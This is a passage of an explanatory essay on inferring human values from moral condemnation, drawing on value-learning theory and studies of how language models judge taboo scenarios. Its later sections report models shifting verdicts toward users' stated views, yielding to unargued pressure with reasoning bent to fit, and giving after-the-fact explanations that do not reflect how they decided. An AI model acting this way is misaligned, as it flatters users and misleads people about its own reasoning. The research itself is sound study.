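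They then show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy will do. A woman who condemns Julie and Mark in every version of the story might therefore value anything. She might even value incest and have a planner that makes her condemn it anyway.

Other gaps in what behaviour reveals are less serious. Doubling all of someone's rewards, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change her order of preference, so the learner doesn't need to know which version is right. The learner can resolve some other gaps by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But a person who might be irrational could be irrational in all of them, so watching her in more environments may not help.

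A system that acts on the wrong values could do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied systems that receive corrupted information about their rewards. Whatever such a system does, it falls short of the best course of action under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall. A cautious system therefore can't find a course of action that is reasonably good for every set of values a person might have.

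### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data and choose the simplest, a practice known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. They identify three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

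- The person values nothing, and her planner is just a record of her policy.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She values the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the option she likes least.

Each of these three explanations takes only a few more symbols to write down than the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. These three are therefore close to the shortest possible.

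The first is an extreme form of the error reading, since it treats nothing the woman does, including her condemnation, as reflecting a value. The second treats condemning Julie and Mark as something she wants for its own sake, and rules out mistakes of any kind. So a preference for simplicity doesn't even stop the learner from choosing one of the two extremes.

A preference for simple explanations also can't rule out one that reverses the woman's values. Suppose she cares about the siblings and is a little careless. A learner can reverse all her values in its model, so that she wants the siblings to suffer, and also reverse her planner, so that she acts against her values. The two reversals cancel out, so the model predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that considering a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

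The last part of their argument is less certain. They claim that a realistic account of a person's values and biases is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how biased she is in every situation. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A realistic account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person may change her opinion after hearing an argument.

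But a long account of someone's values isn't necessarily longer than the shortest account of her behaviour, because human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest way to describe it may be in terms of desires, beliefs and biases. In that case, the realistic explanation would be the simplest, and the absurd ones, which copy the policy and add a few symbols, would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they haven't proved otherwise, and call their claim a conjecture.

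Even if that conjecture is false, the learner can't rule out the mirror image. Suppose the mirror image takes ten more binary digits to write down than the truth. A learner that halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra digit would favour the truth by about 1,000 to 1. Those are good odds, but observing more behaviour would never improve them, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The less absurd alternatives are a bigger worry. In the formula for *S*, setting *t* to 2 and *b* to 0 is exactly as simple as setting *t* to 0 and *b* to 2. A learner that prefers simplicity would also favour either of these over *t* = 1 and *b* = 1, although many people's condemnation may well be a mixture.

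Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't undermine physics in the same way. A physicist could explain everything that happens by a single law that lists every event in order, yet physicists have used simplicity to find much better laws. They mainly want their theories to make correct predictions, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use. The choice does matter for values, because a system that tries to give people what they want will act differently depending on which explanation it accepts, even if both predict the same verdicts.

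### The assumptions people make about one another

People still judge each other's motives routinely, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which nobody could have derived from behaviour alone. One might be that people usually choose somewhat sensibly, which would rule out the woman who always picks what she likes least. A designer can build such assumptions into a learner.

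Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, described an optimistic scenario in which a learner needs only a few labelled examples. Someone tells it that the effect of social security numbers on prices is a bias, and that people are at least weakly rational. The learner then understands roughly what a bias is, and can learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without that initial information, it would treat the papers only as more human behaviour, and could not use them as evidence about values.

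In his pessimistic scenario, values and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. One of his examples is the moral preference for purity, which he says reuses part of the emotion of disgust. If he is right, a learner that has seen examples of disgust as a bias might also classify a sincere objection to incest as a bias. Harmless taboo scenarios look more like the pessimistic case, because the people who would have to label the examples disagree about them. Psychologists and philosophers disagree on whether being siblings should affect the verdict on Julie and Mark, while it's easy to agree that a social security number shouldn't affect the price of chocolate.

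Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may eat too much cake and disapprove of doing so. Her values are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from bias. This comparison would reduce the number of assumptions but not eliminate them, because someone still has to decide whether her eating or her disapproval is biased. It would also miss a bias that affects both.

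Looking at how people reach their decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have it. Her call fits either motive because her belief about Bob's hand is different in each case.

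If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, though we would have to trust that a variable labelled "cards" stood for the cards. To read a person's motives from her brain, we would need to know what each part of its activity means, and nobody knows that for moral condemnation.

### Inferring beliefs and biases along with values

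In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed how much a learner can infer about an agent if it considers only a few kinds of planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a simulated diner walks around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. At each step, the probability that she takes a given action is proportional to *e*^(*α* × *U*), where *U* is how much she expects to enjoy the results and *α* is how reliably she picks the better option. If *α* is 0, she moves at random.

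The learner has to infer how much she likes each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how strongly she favours immediate pleasure, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how large *α* is. It starts by treating all values within certain limits as equally likely, then calculates how probable her walk would be under each combination and applies Bayes's rule. The result is a joint probability for all the unknowns, which shows how conclusions about her tastes depend on conclusions about her beliefs.

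In one example, the diner takes a long route past a Noodle Shop, which is closed, and eats at the Vegetarian Cafe. She may have gone the long way round to avoid a tempting Donut Store, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident the shop was open, but reveals nothing about how much she likes them if she knew it was closed. Similarly, a learner can infer from a condemnation how much someone cares about harm only if it has some idea of whether that person expected any.

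In another example, a diner goes to the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. A learner that allowed only for random slips would conclude that she prefers donuts. Evans and his colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because the Donut Store visits could be lapses and she seems to have taken a detour on her way to the cafe to avoid temptation. When the researchers showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) said that she preferred the cafe, which is close to an even split.

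The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by leaving most planners out. It can't conclude that the diner always picks the restaurant she hates, because it includes no planner that behaves that way. Leaving planners out is a normative assumption, and a reasonable one for choices about where to eat lunch. But if the model also leaves out the diner's real bias, the learner will attribute the effects of that bias to random noise or to tastes she doesn't have.

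A model of this kind for taboo acts would need a list of ways in which a condemnation can go wrong. The list should include beliefs in harm that people form because of their verdict. A learner that considers only beliefs formed before the verdict would be as overconfident as the learner that arrived at 0.50 in the invented example. The model's results would also need to be checked. Evans and his colleagues checked theirs against the opinions of ordinary people, and said that finding another standard was a priority for later work. Another standard is essential for the case of Julie and Mark, because ordinary people would be explaining a reaction that most of them share.

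### What other kinds of data can settle

Research since 2025 has made it clearer what a learner has to know, or be able to ask, before it can separate beliefs from values. But behaviour alone still can't single out one reward function, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how economists and machine-learning researchers independently arrived at similar mathematics and face the same problem.

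Beliefs are easier to recover when the researcher already knows what people want. In the experiments with the two cages, everyone was presumably trying to choose correctly. *Who is More Bayesian* shows that their choices can reveal their beliefs, provided they sometimes slip and pick the cage they think less likely. If someone never slips, her choices reveal only which cage she thinks is more likely. But people slip more often when they think the chances are nearly even, so how often they slip shows how confident they are.

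*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who must decide how much to find out before they choose. In the simplest version of its model, a researcher who doesn't know what people believed beforehand can recover some of their values, but only certain features of the rest. If the researcher knows all their values, their choices also reveal their beliefs, including false ones. With taboo acts, the values are the main thing in dispute, so a learner can't treat them as known in order to infer the beliefs.

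A learner could try to establish people's values first, using choices between options whose outcomes are certain, where beliefs make no difference. It could work out from these how much people value each outcome, and then use choices between uncertain options to infer how their beliefs are distributed. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that this works for a certain class of models. The proof assumes that the researcher knows how often people choose each option from every possible pair.

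For condemnation, the equivalent would be to collect verdicts on acts that certainly hurt someone and on acts that certainly hurt nobody. Harmless taboo scenarios are supposed to describe the second kind, but the credulity checks showed that most readers don't accept that the acts are certain to be harmless. The procedure also wouldn't separate *t* from *b*, because a bias against incest would affect verdicts even when the outcome is certain.

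A method that works with unlimited data may also achieve very little with a realistic amount. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested this on simulated choices. Under uncertainty, an option's appeal depends on each outcome's perceived probability multiplied by its value, so a learner can explain the same choice by a higher probability or a higher value. From the simulated choices, he could accurately estimate how consistently they followed expected value, but could hardly narrow down the beliefs and values. He then replaced some of the choices with ones where the learner knew the probabilities. In principle this is enough to identify the values, but with the same total number of choices it narrowed the range of estimates by less than 1%. Other designs might do better, but a proof of identifiability doesn't guarantee that a few hundred verdicts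 will be enough.

The learner could instead ask people directly what they believe. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines how to ask for a belief alongside a decision without changing the decision. One of its assumptions is that the decision doesn't affect the belief. If condemning Julie and Mark makes people think the siblings will suffer, this assumption fails, and people who answer honestly about harm may describe a belief they didn't hold before the verdict.

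People's beliefs affect the comparisons that developers use to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing what participants believed about a system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. For example, someone may prefer that a robot take a risky route because she expects it to drive perfectly. A learner that doesn't account for this expectation will conclude that she likes the route itself.

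Developers can also try to make people fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports studies that tried to get people to state preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. For taboo acts, a developer might tell raters to judge the story as if harm were impossible. But the interviewer in Royzman and colleagues' study gave much the same instruction, and it changed the reasons people gave without changing what most of them believed. If raters responded the same way, their answers would appear to fit the model, and the learner would mistake their remaining condemnation for a terminal value.

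People may also still be working out what they think while the learner observes them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the values of someone who starts out making poor choices and improves with experience. They prove that some inference methods work in this situation and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The person they model has fixed values and gets better at pursuing them, so her later choices are a better guide to those values than her earlier ones. A woman who stops condemning Julie and Mark halfway through an interview may be improving in this sense, but she may also just be tired of arguing. If a learner gives her last answer the most weight in both cases, it will sometimes mistake the effect of the interviewer's persistence for her values.

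## What language models have learned from human condemnation

Chatbot developers already train their systems on human moral verdicts, although nobody can reliably separate the values in those verdicts from the mistakes. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which includes many remarks about right and wrong. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Neither step requires anyone to record whether the writers or raters thought somebody would get hurt.

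### Verdicts as training data

In the early 2020s, some researchers tried to teach morality more directly by collecting verdicts. Delphi, a 2021 system that answered everyday moral questions, learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank. The bank contains about 1.7 million judgments, which its makers took from several earlier collections and rewrote as questions and answers (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*). They released it as a description of what the participants thought rather than a standard for behaviour.

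ETHICS, a benchmark from the same period, has more than 130,000 short scenarios, many of them written and labelled by online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. In one, the narrator says, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat," and the label records whether this was clearly wrong, but not whether the workers were thinking of harm to the dog or of the neighbour's trust.

ETHICS also excludes ambiguous items, for example those on which fewer than four out of five raters agreed. This makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but it hides disagreement from a value learner. Suppose 70% of raters would condemn each of many stories like Julie and Mark's, and five raters judge each story. At least four will condemn it in 53% of cases, and at least four will approve in 3%. The other 44% would be dropped. About 94% of the remaining stories would be labeled "wrong", so a learner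 would see near-unanimity about stories that 30% of raters would not condemn.

Developers now rely more on comparisons between whole answers, and these can change the reasons a model gives. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) examined 12 versions of one model, each trained on a different set of comparisons. They scored the reasons each version gave in life-and-death dilemmas from −1 (entirely about duties) to +1 (entirely about consequences). The original model scored 0.17, and the new versions between 0.12 and 0.41. The people who made the comparisons probably didn't intend this effect.

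Some developers also write down how a model should behave. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones. If a developer asks a model to depart from common opinion, the model's verdicts become worse evidence of what people think.

Models can reproduce many human verdicts without ratings or written principles. Alizadeh and his co-authors had four models, trained only to predict text, label moral claims true or false. A search procedure then adjusted the labels until each was easy to predict from the others and few contradicted one another. The procedure used no human labels, but its results matched the human labels in the Norm Bank at least 81% of the time for every model. On everyday moral questions from ETHICS, one model's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%.

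Alizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. But the models may simply have absorbed common opinion, and a widely shared prejudice can be as coherent as a widely shared value. Either way, deleting unexplained condemnations from the ratings would not remove them from the model, because it would already have been trained on text that contains them.

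### GPT-5 and the dead dog

The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports how three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, judged harmless taboo scenarios. The models responded much as people do, but they condemned the acts slightly less and were slightly less inclined to have anyone prevent them. How bothersome a model found an act predicted whether it would call the act wrong, but how harmful it found the act did not. Haidt and colleagues had reported a similar pattern among the groups of people who condemned such acts most. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and no dumbfounding test of newer ones has been found.

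The researchers conclude that the structure of intuitive moral judgment can emerge from language alone. But this doesn't show what causes the judgment in people. Similarly, a novelist who has never been seasick can describe seasickness convincingly from other people's accounts, but the description wouldn't show what causes it.

All three readings of condemnation predict that people will be bothered by acts they call wrong, whether their disgust misleads them, they expect the siblings to suffer, or they think incest is wrong in itself. A model could learn to connect "wrong" with "bothersome" from any of these people's writing. It could do so without being bothered by anything, since it only has to learn which answers people tend to give together.

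The lack of a link with harm seems more informative, because people who expect harm should also report it. However, if a model's harm ratings always follow the stipulation of harmlessness, they will hardly vary and so can't predict much. The credulity checks found that people often reject the stipulation. A model might therefore condemn Julie and Mark as people do, but without the expectation of harm that leads many people to condemn them. It would then appear to hold a terminal value, even though it had learned the verdict from people who were worried about the siblings.

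Models don't always reproduce human taboos either. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), an assessment based on reproductive ethics, reports model answers that conflict with basic moral intuitions, including one about conception between immediate family members. It gives models' lack of lived experience and moral feeling as the likely cause. Another possibility is that the taboo is harder to recognise in a technical question than in a story like Julie and Mark's. This case also involves the genetic risk that Julie and Mark avoided, so even a model that cared only about harm should have noticed the problem.

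The second study in the dead-dog preprint tested GPT-5 as an agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when directly asked. It always refused in a control scenario where the user was openly malicious. The researchers see its compliance with the taboo requests as a failure to act on its moral judgment.

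Whether it is a failure depends on what the verdicts were meant to express. GPT-5's conduct resembles the view of participants in Haidt and colleagues' interviews who called an act wrong but wouldn't stop it, although helping with an act goes further than not stopping it.

GPT-5's verdicts suggest that it objects to the taboo itself, but its conduct suggests that it objects mainly to harm, so a learner would infer different values from each. This difference may exist because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests but not to act on its other moral verdicts. The control scenario can't confirm this, because the model may have been reacting to the user's stated malice rather than to the expected harm.

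Models from other companies may behave differently. In a benchmark described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a moral duty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. These requests did not involve harmless taboos, so they don't show whether either model would help someone cook the dog.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

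A language model can give a reason for any verdict, so a learner might hope to find the basis for the verdict by asking. To test how much the timing of the reasons matters, Samway and his co-authors wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. They told the models either to reason before deciding or to decide and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable.

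| Order | Lean of the reasons (−1 duties, +1 consequences) | Larger group saved, when sizes differed |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then decide | 0.05 | 79% |
| Decide, then explain | 0.23 | 64% |

Samway and colleagues conclude that models favour duties when they reason before choosing and consequences when they explain a choice afterwards. But the earlier reasoning's average of 0.05 is almost exactly balanced, so it favours duties only in comparison with the later explanations. The two rows also describe different runs, in which the models often made different choices, so they are not two explanations of the same decision.

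Samway and his co-authors also found that the reasons a model gave before deciding were generally more closely related to how often it saved the larger group than the reasons it gave afterwards. The later explanations may therefore reflect what people expect to hear more than how the model decided. If the same happens with taboo acts, a learner that collects explanations after the verdict will overestimate how much the verdict depends on consequences. They didn't test this, and somebody's life is at stake in all their dilemmas, so consequences are an obvious thing to mention.

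Models' descriptions of how difficult they find a choice raise a similar problem. *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, describes research in which chatbots rated tragic trade-offs, where two important values conflict, as very difficult but made the same choice in almost every trial. They always put human safety ahead of the environment, education and employment. A person can also find a choice painful and never waver, so this consistency doesn't prove that the ratings were false. But a model could have learned to call such choices difficult because people do.

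### Verdicts that change with the conversation

If a person still condemns an act after hearing every counterargument, that is some evidence that she holds a value. The same test is harder to interpret with a language model, because its verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A simulated user described one of 200 dilemmas, mentioned one consideration for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The models ignored irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, and took account of relevant new facts. But swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and putting them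 in separate messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%.

When the considerations came in separate messages, the models gave more weight to the later one. In a dumbfounding interview, the counterarguments always come after the verdict. A model that stopped condemning Julie and Mark halfway through might therefore have done so only because the counterarguments came last. Researchers could test this by mentioning the contraception at the start of half the conversations.

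When the user stated a view near the start of a conversation, the two Gemini models and GPT moved towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude showed no significant shift. Tennant and colleagues also found more language justifying the user's preferred view in these conversations, especially right after the user stated it. Because the reasons changed along with the verdicts, reading them wouldn't necessarily reveal the user's influence. However, the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and a model's verdict on incest may be harder to change.

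Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models give way more readily to good advice than to bad. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without offering any argument. The moral questions came from ETHICS, whose labels they treated as correct. The table shows how often the models changed their answers under strong pressure.

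| Questions and instructions | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 32% | 40% |
| Moral questions | 37% | 37% |
| Moral questions, reasoning step by step | 51% | 51% |
| Moral questions, told to judge independently | 16% | 17% |

Telling the models to reason step by step made them more responsive to pressure in both directions, and telling them to judge independently made them less responsive. Neither instruction helped them distinguish good advice from bad on moral questions.

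A simpler explanation for what Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness is that the models' answers were unrelated to the moral labels to begin with. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the labels only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce on questions with two options. Pressure away from the labels would then be as likely to change an answer as pressure towards them. Models from the same Llama family did much better on ETHICS in Alizadeh et al., so the way Kim and Flanigan presented the questions may have hidden what the models had learned. Kim and Flanigan also tested older models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

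Kim and Flanigan classified 500 cases in which a model reasoned step by step and then gave in to misleading pressure. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the right answer in 35% of cases before the model gave the wrong one. On moral questions, this happened in only 16%, and in 82% the pressure had affected the reasoning itself. Someone reading that reasoning to learn why the model reached its verdict would find an argument for the verdict, although the model had switched to it because of the pressure.

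The wording of a question can also determine the verdict. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A model with a strong enough bias toward "no" would give that answer both when asked whether Julie and Mark did wrong and when asked whether what they did was OK. A learner that asked only one of these questions would mistake this bias for a firm verdict.

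### Harm and sanctity inside a model

Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity much more freely than a brain's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks in that activity for the separate concerns proposed by moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care covers harm, while sanctity covers purity and many taboos.

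They gave 14 models short stories about violations of each kind and recorded each model's internal activity as long lists of numbers. To get a "direction" for sanctity, they subtracted the average for other stories from the average for sanctity stories, and they did the same for the other concerns. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions distinguished posts about its own concern from comparison posts, though the weakest did so only a little better than chance.

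The researchers tested whether the directions affect a model's answers by changing its activity while it filled in a morality questionnaire. Adding the direction for a concern raised the model's score on that concern, and subtracting it lowered the score. The effect was clear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

Yu and colleagues take these results to support moral foundations theory over Gray's view that moral judgment is about harm. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the directions exist. People use different words to write about incest and about assault, so a model that predicts text has to distinguish the two even if people condemn both because of harm. Some of the directions also came from comparing one concern with the others, which cancels out anything the concerns share, including any element of harm.

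Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for such a shared element by comparing sentences about each concern with neutral sentences instead. He studied three smaller models and added liberty as a sixth concern. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average for a matched set of non-moral topics was 0.013. The shared element could be harm, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't rule out a general sense of wrongness or just emotional intensity.

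The most consistent pairing was between care and sanctity. Gray's group might expect this, since they think people see impurity as a kind of harm. But the pairing could also arise because people often write about harm and degradation together, for example when they describe sexual abuse.

A more direct test would suppress the direction for care while a model judges Julie and Mark. If the model condemned them as strongly as before, its verdict would probably not depend on expected harm, the term *h* × *p* in the formula for *S*. Yu et al.'s method makes this experiment possible, though they measured answers to questionnaires rather than verdicts on taboo stories. The result would apply only to the model, not to the people whose writing it learned from.

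## What a learner should ask, and how it should act while unsure

A learner that can talk to people can gather more evidence than their verdicts. It can change one detail of a story and ask again, or ask people what they think of their own reactions.

### Changing the risk of harm

The most direct test of the harm-belief reading keeps the act the same and varies the chance that it hurts somebody. A woman who condemns the family for eating their dog could judge versions in which the meat has a 1 in 10 chance of making a child ill, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10 million. If her condemnation weakens as the risk falls, harm contributes to it. The test can't show how much of the remaining condemnation comes from the taboo and how much from bias.

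In their study of protected values, Baron and Leshner used this design to ask about genetically engineered wheat. They asked 49 people to imagine they were regulators and to rate the wheat at different levels of risk. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. After rating each combination of harm and benefit, participants could say that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

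| Chance of harm | Approval without an absolute objection | Approval despite an absolute objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

A learner that took "only if there is no harm" literally would have mispredicted many of these answers. But Baron and Leshner point out that some people may treat a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero, so the 43% may not show that people would trade the harm for a benefit. The software also asked people to redo their answers if they rated a riskier option above a safer one, so the answers are more consistent than they might otherwise have been.

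With taboo acts, the main danger is that people won't believe the stated odds. Someone who doubts that Julie and Mark's relationship survived will also doubt that it had a 99% chance of surviving. After a respondent reads each version, a learner should therefore ask how risky she thinks the act was, and compare her verdicts with her own estimates.

### Trying the principle on another case

If a woman says that eating the dog was wrong because it had been a companion, the learner can ask her about a family that eats a pet hen killed by a car. If she has no objection, companionship alone can't be her reason. The question tests whether her stated reason supports her verdict, and it works for both harms and terminal values.

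Comparing people's general principles with their judgments about specific cases can easily make them look more inconsistent than they are. Baron and Leshner cite a 1983 survey in which 89% of Americans agreed with free speech for all "no matter what their views might be", but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis appear on public television. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, since a person can support someone's right to speak without thinking it includes airtime. McHugh and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested the harm principle with questions about boxing and rugby.

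One remedy is to let people supply the difficult case themselves, so that they at least recognise it as an exception. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, participants said in 51 cases that no benefit could justify some outcome, and the researchers then asked for a counterexample. Participants thought of one in about two thirds of the cases, but in roughly half of those they still said that no benefit could justify the outcome. The learner should therefore record both the rule and the exception.

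### Asking again weeks later

Repeating the question a few weeks later tests for noise, because a passing mood or a slip is unlikely to recur. A prejudice usually persists, so repetition doesn't test for bias.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a person's moral choices vary. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

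A learner can use these figures to check its assumptions. Under the logistic rule, someone whose condemnation has a strength of 2 should condemn an act on 88% of occasions, so if she is asked ten times, about one answer should differ. If she condemns it all ten times, the learner has probably mistaken disagreement between people for carelessness in one person's answers.

Not every change is noise, however. Some participants came to rely more on whichever feature of the patients mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, or been tired and wanted a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which, and that researchers also need to ask people why they changed.

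Taboo stories are also harder to use twice with the same person. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the patients' features and swapped their positions on the screen so that people wouldn't recognise a choice they had seen before. But a story about a family eating its dog is hard to forget. If a woman gives the same verdict a month later, she may just remember her first answer, so the learner would do better to use a new story with the same structure.

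### Whether she wants the reaction to count

None of these questions separates a terminal value from a bias that the person has had for years. To tell them apart, the learner has to ask whether she would want a system acting for her to take the reaction into account or ignore it, as she might want it to ignore her fear of spiders. Baron and Leshner's definition makes this question central, because they treat values as judgments that people endorse on reflection. On their account, someone can therefore act against a value, feel guilty, and still hold it.

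At this point in the invented example, the woman still condemned the act, had no reason, and believed it was harmless. The learner gave a probability of 0.52 to the error reading, 0.03 to harm belief and 0.45 to terminal value. Suppose it now asks whether she wants her reaction to count, and she says yes after thinking about it. The likelihoods of that answer under those three readings might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, respectively. People sometimes defend their mistakes, and people who expect harm may want to keep the reaction as a warning.

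Multiplying and rescaling the unrounded probabilities gives 0.27 for error, 0.02 for harm belief and 0.70 for terminal value. If she says no instead, the likelihoods are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the results are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10.

The 0.3 likelihood that a mistaken person says yes matters most. If pride raises it to 0.7, her answer leaves the probability of error at 0.47 and that of terminal value at 0.51, so the learner knows hardly more than before.

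Reflection may also have less effect than the question implies. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to repeat an experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene. Czech students read about consensual sibling incest and either a strong or a weak argument defending it, and some had two minutes to think about the argument. The studies had 347 and 717 students, and in both, the extra time did not change how much the argument's strength mattered. Two minutes is a short time, but it's longer than most raters spend on an item.

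Thinking about reasons can also shift people's answers in one direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who considered the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If the same happens with taboo acts, a learner that asks people to reflect will find more terminal values. That could be because reflection reveals them, or because rules come to mind more easily than consequences when people are asked to justify themselves.

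### How questioning can create answers

A designer might respond to these difficulties by asking more questions. Baron and Leshner suggest something similar, "a kind of cognitive therapy" for absolute values, in which an interviewer asks for counterexamples, describes conflicts with other values, and brings up tiny risks. But when questioned, people can produce an answer, and a defence of it, that they didn't have before.

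Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this with a magic trick. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A slip of paper glued over part of the questionnaire then came off unnoticed, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them.

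Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to notice at least one of the reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They weren't indifferent to these issues, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by 4.4 points on average, and they missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9.

The interviewer stayed neutral and did not press these people to change their minds, only summarising the altered answer ("so you do agree that...") and asking for an explanation. A value learner could do the same by accident. If it misreads a woman's verdict, says "So you believe the family wronged the dog" and asks her to elaborate, she may well explain that view, and the learner will store her explanation as confirmation.

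The statements were about issues such as surveillance, prostitution and immigration, on which many people can see both sides. Hall and colleagues remark that a gut feeling against the reversed view should have alerted people to the switch. Most people seem to have such a feeling about incest, so they might notice if a questionnaire recorded them as approving of it. They may have no such feeling about *why* they condemn it, so a learner that suggests reasons could still lead them to accept reasons that aren't their own.

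The order of the questions can also affect the answers. In another experiment by Baron and Leshner, people accepted 36% of specific risks when they judged them before being asked about their absolute values, and 18% when they judged them afterwards. A learner should therefore ask for a verdict and reasons in the person's own words before it offers any of its own, and vary the order of its questions between people. It should also keep the first answer, because students in the dumbfounding interviews gave up their reasons under pressure while still expecting harm.

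### The cost of a wrong model of people

Even with good questions, the learner needs a model of how people answer them. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate that model has to be. Their first, discouraging result is that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead the learner to infer the wrong values. For any set of observed behaviour, they can construct a person who differs from the model by no more than that small error and would most naturally behave exactly as observed, but for whom the squared error in the inferred values is more than half the largest possible.

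That person is very contrived, because she departs from the model precisely at the actions the learner happened to see. For people who behave more smoothly, Hong and colleagues prove a more useful result:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model

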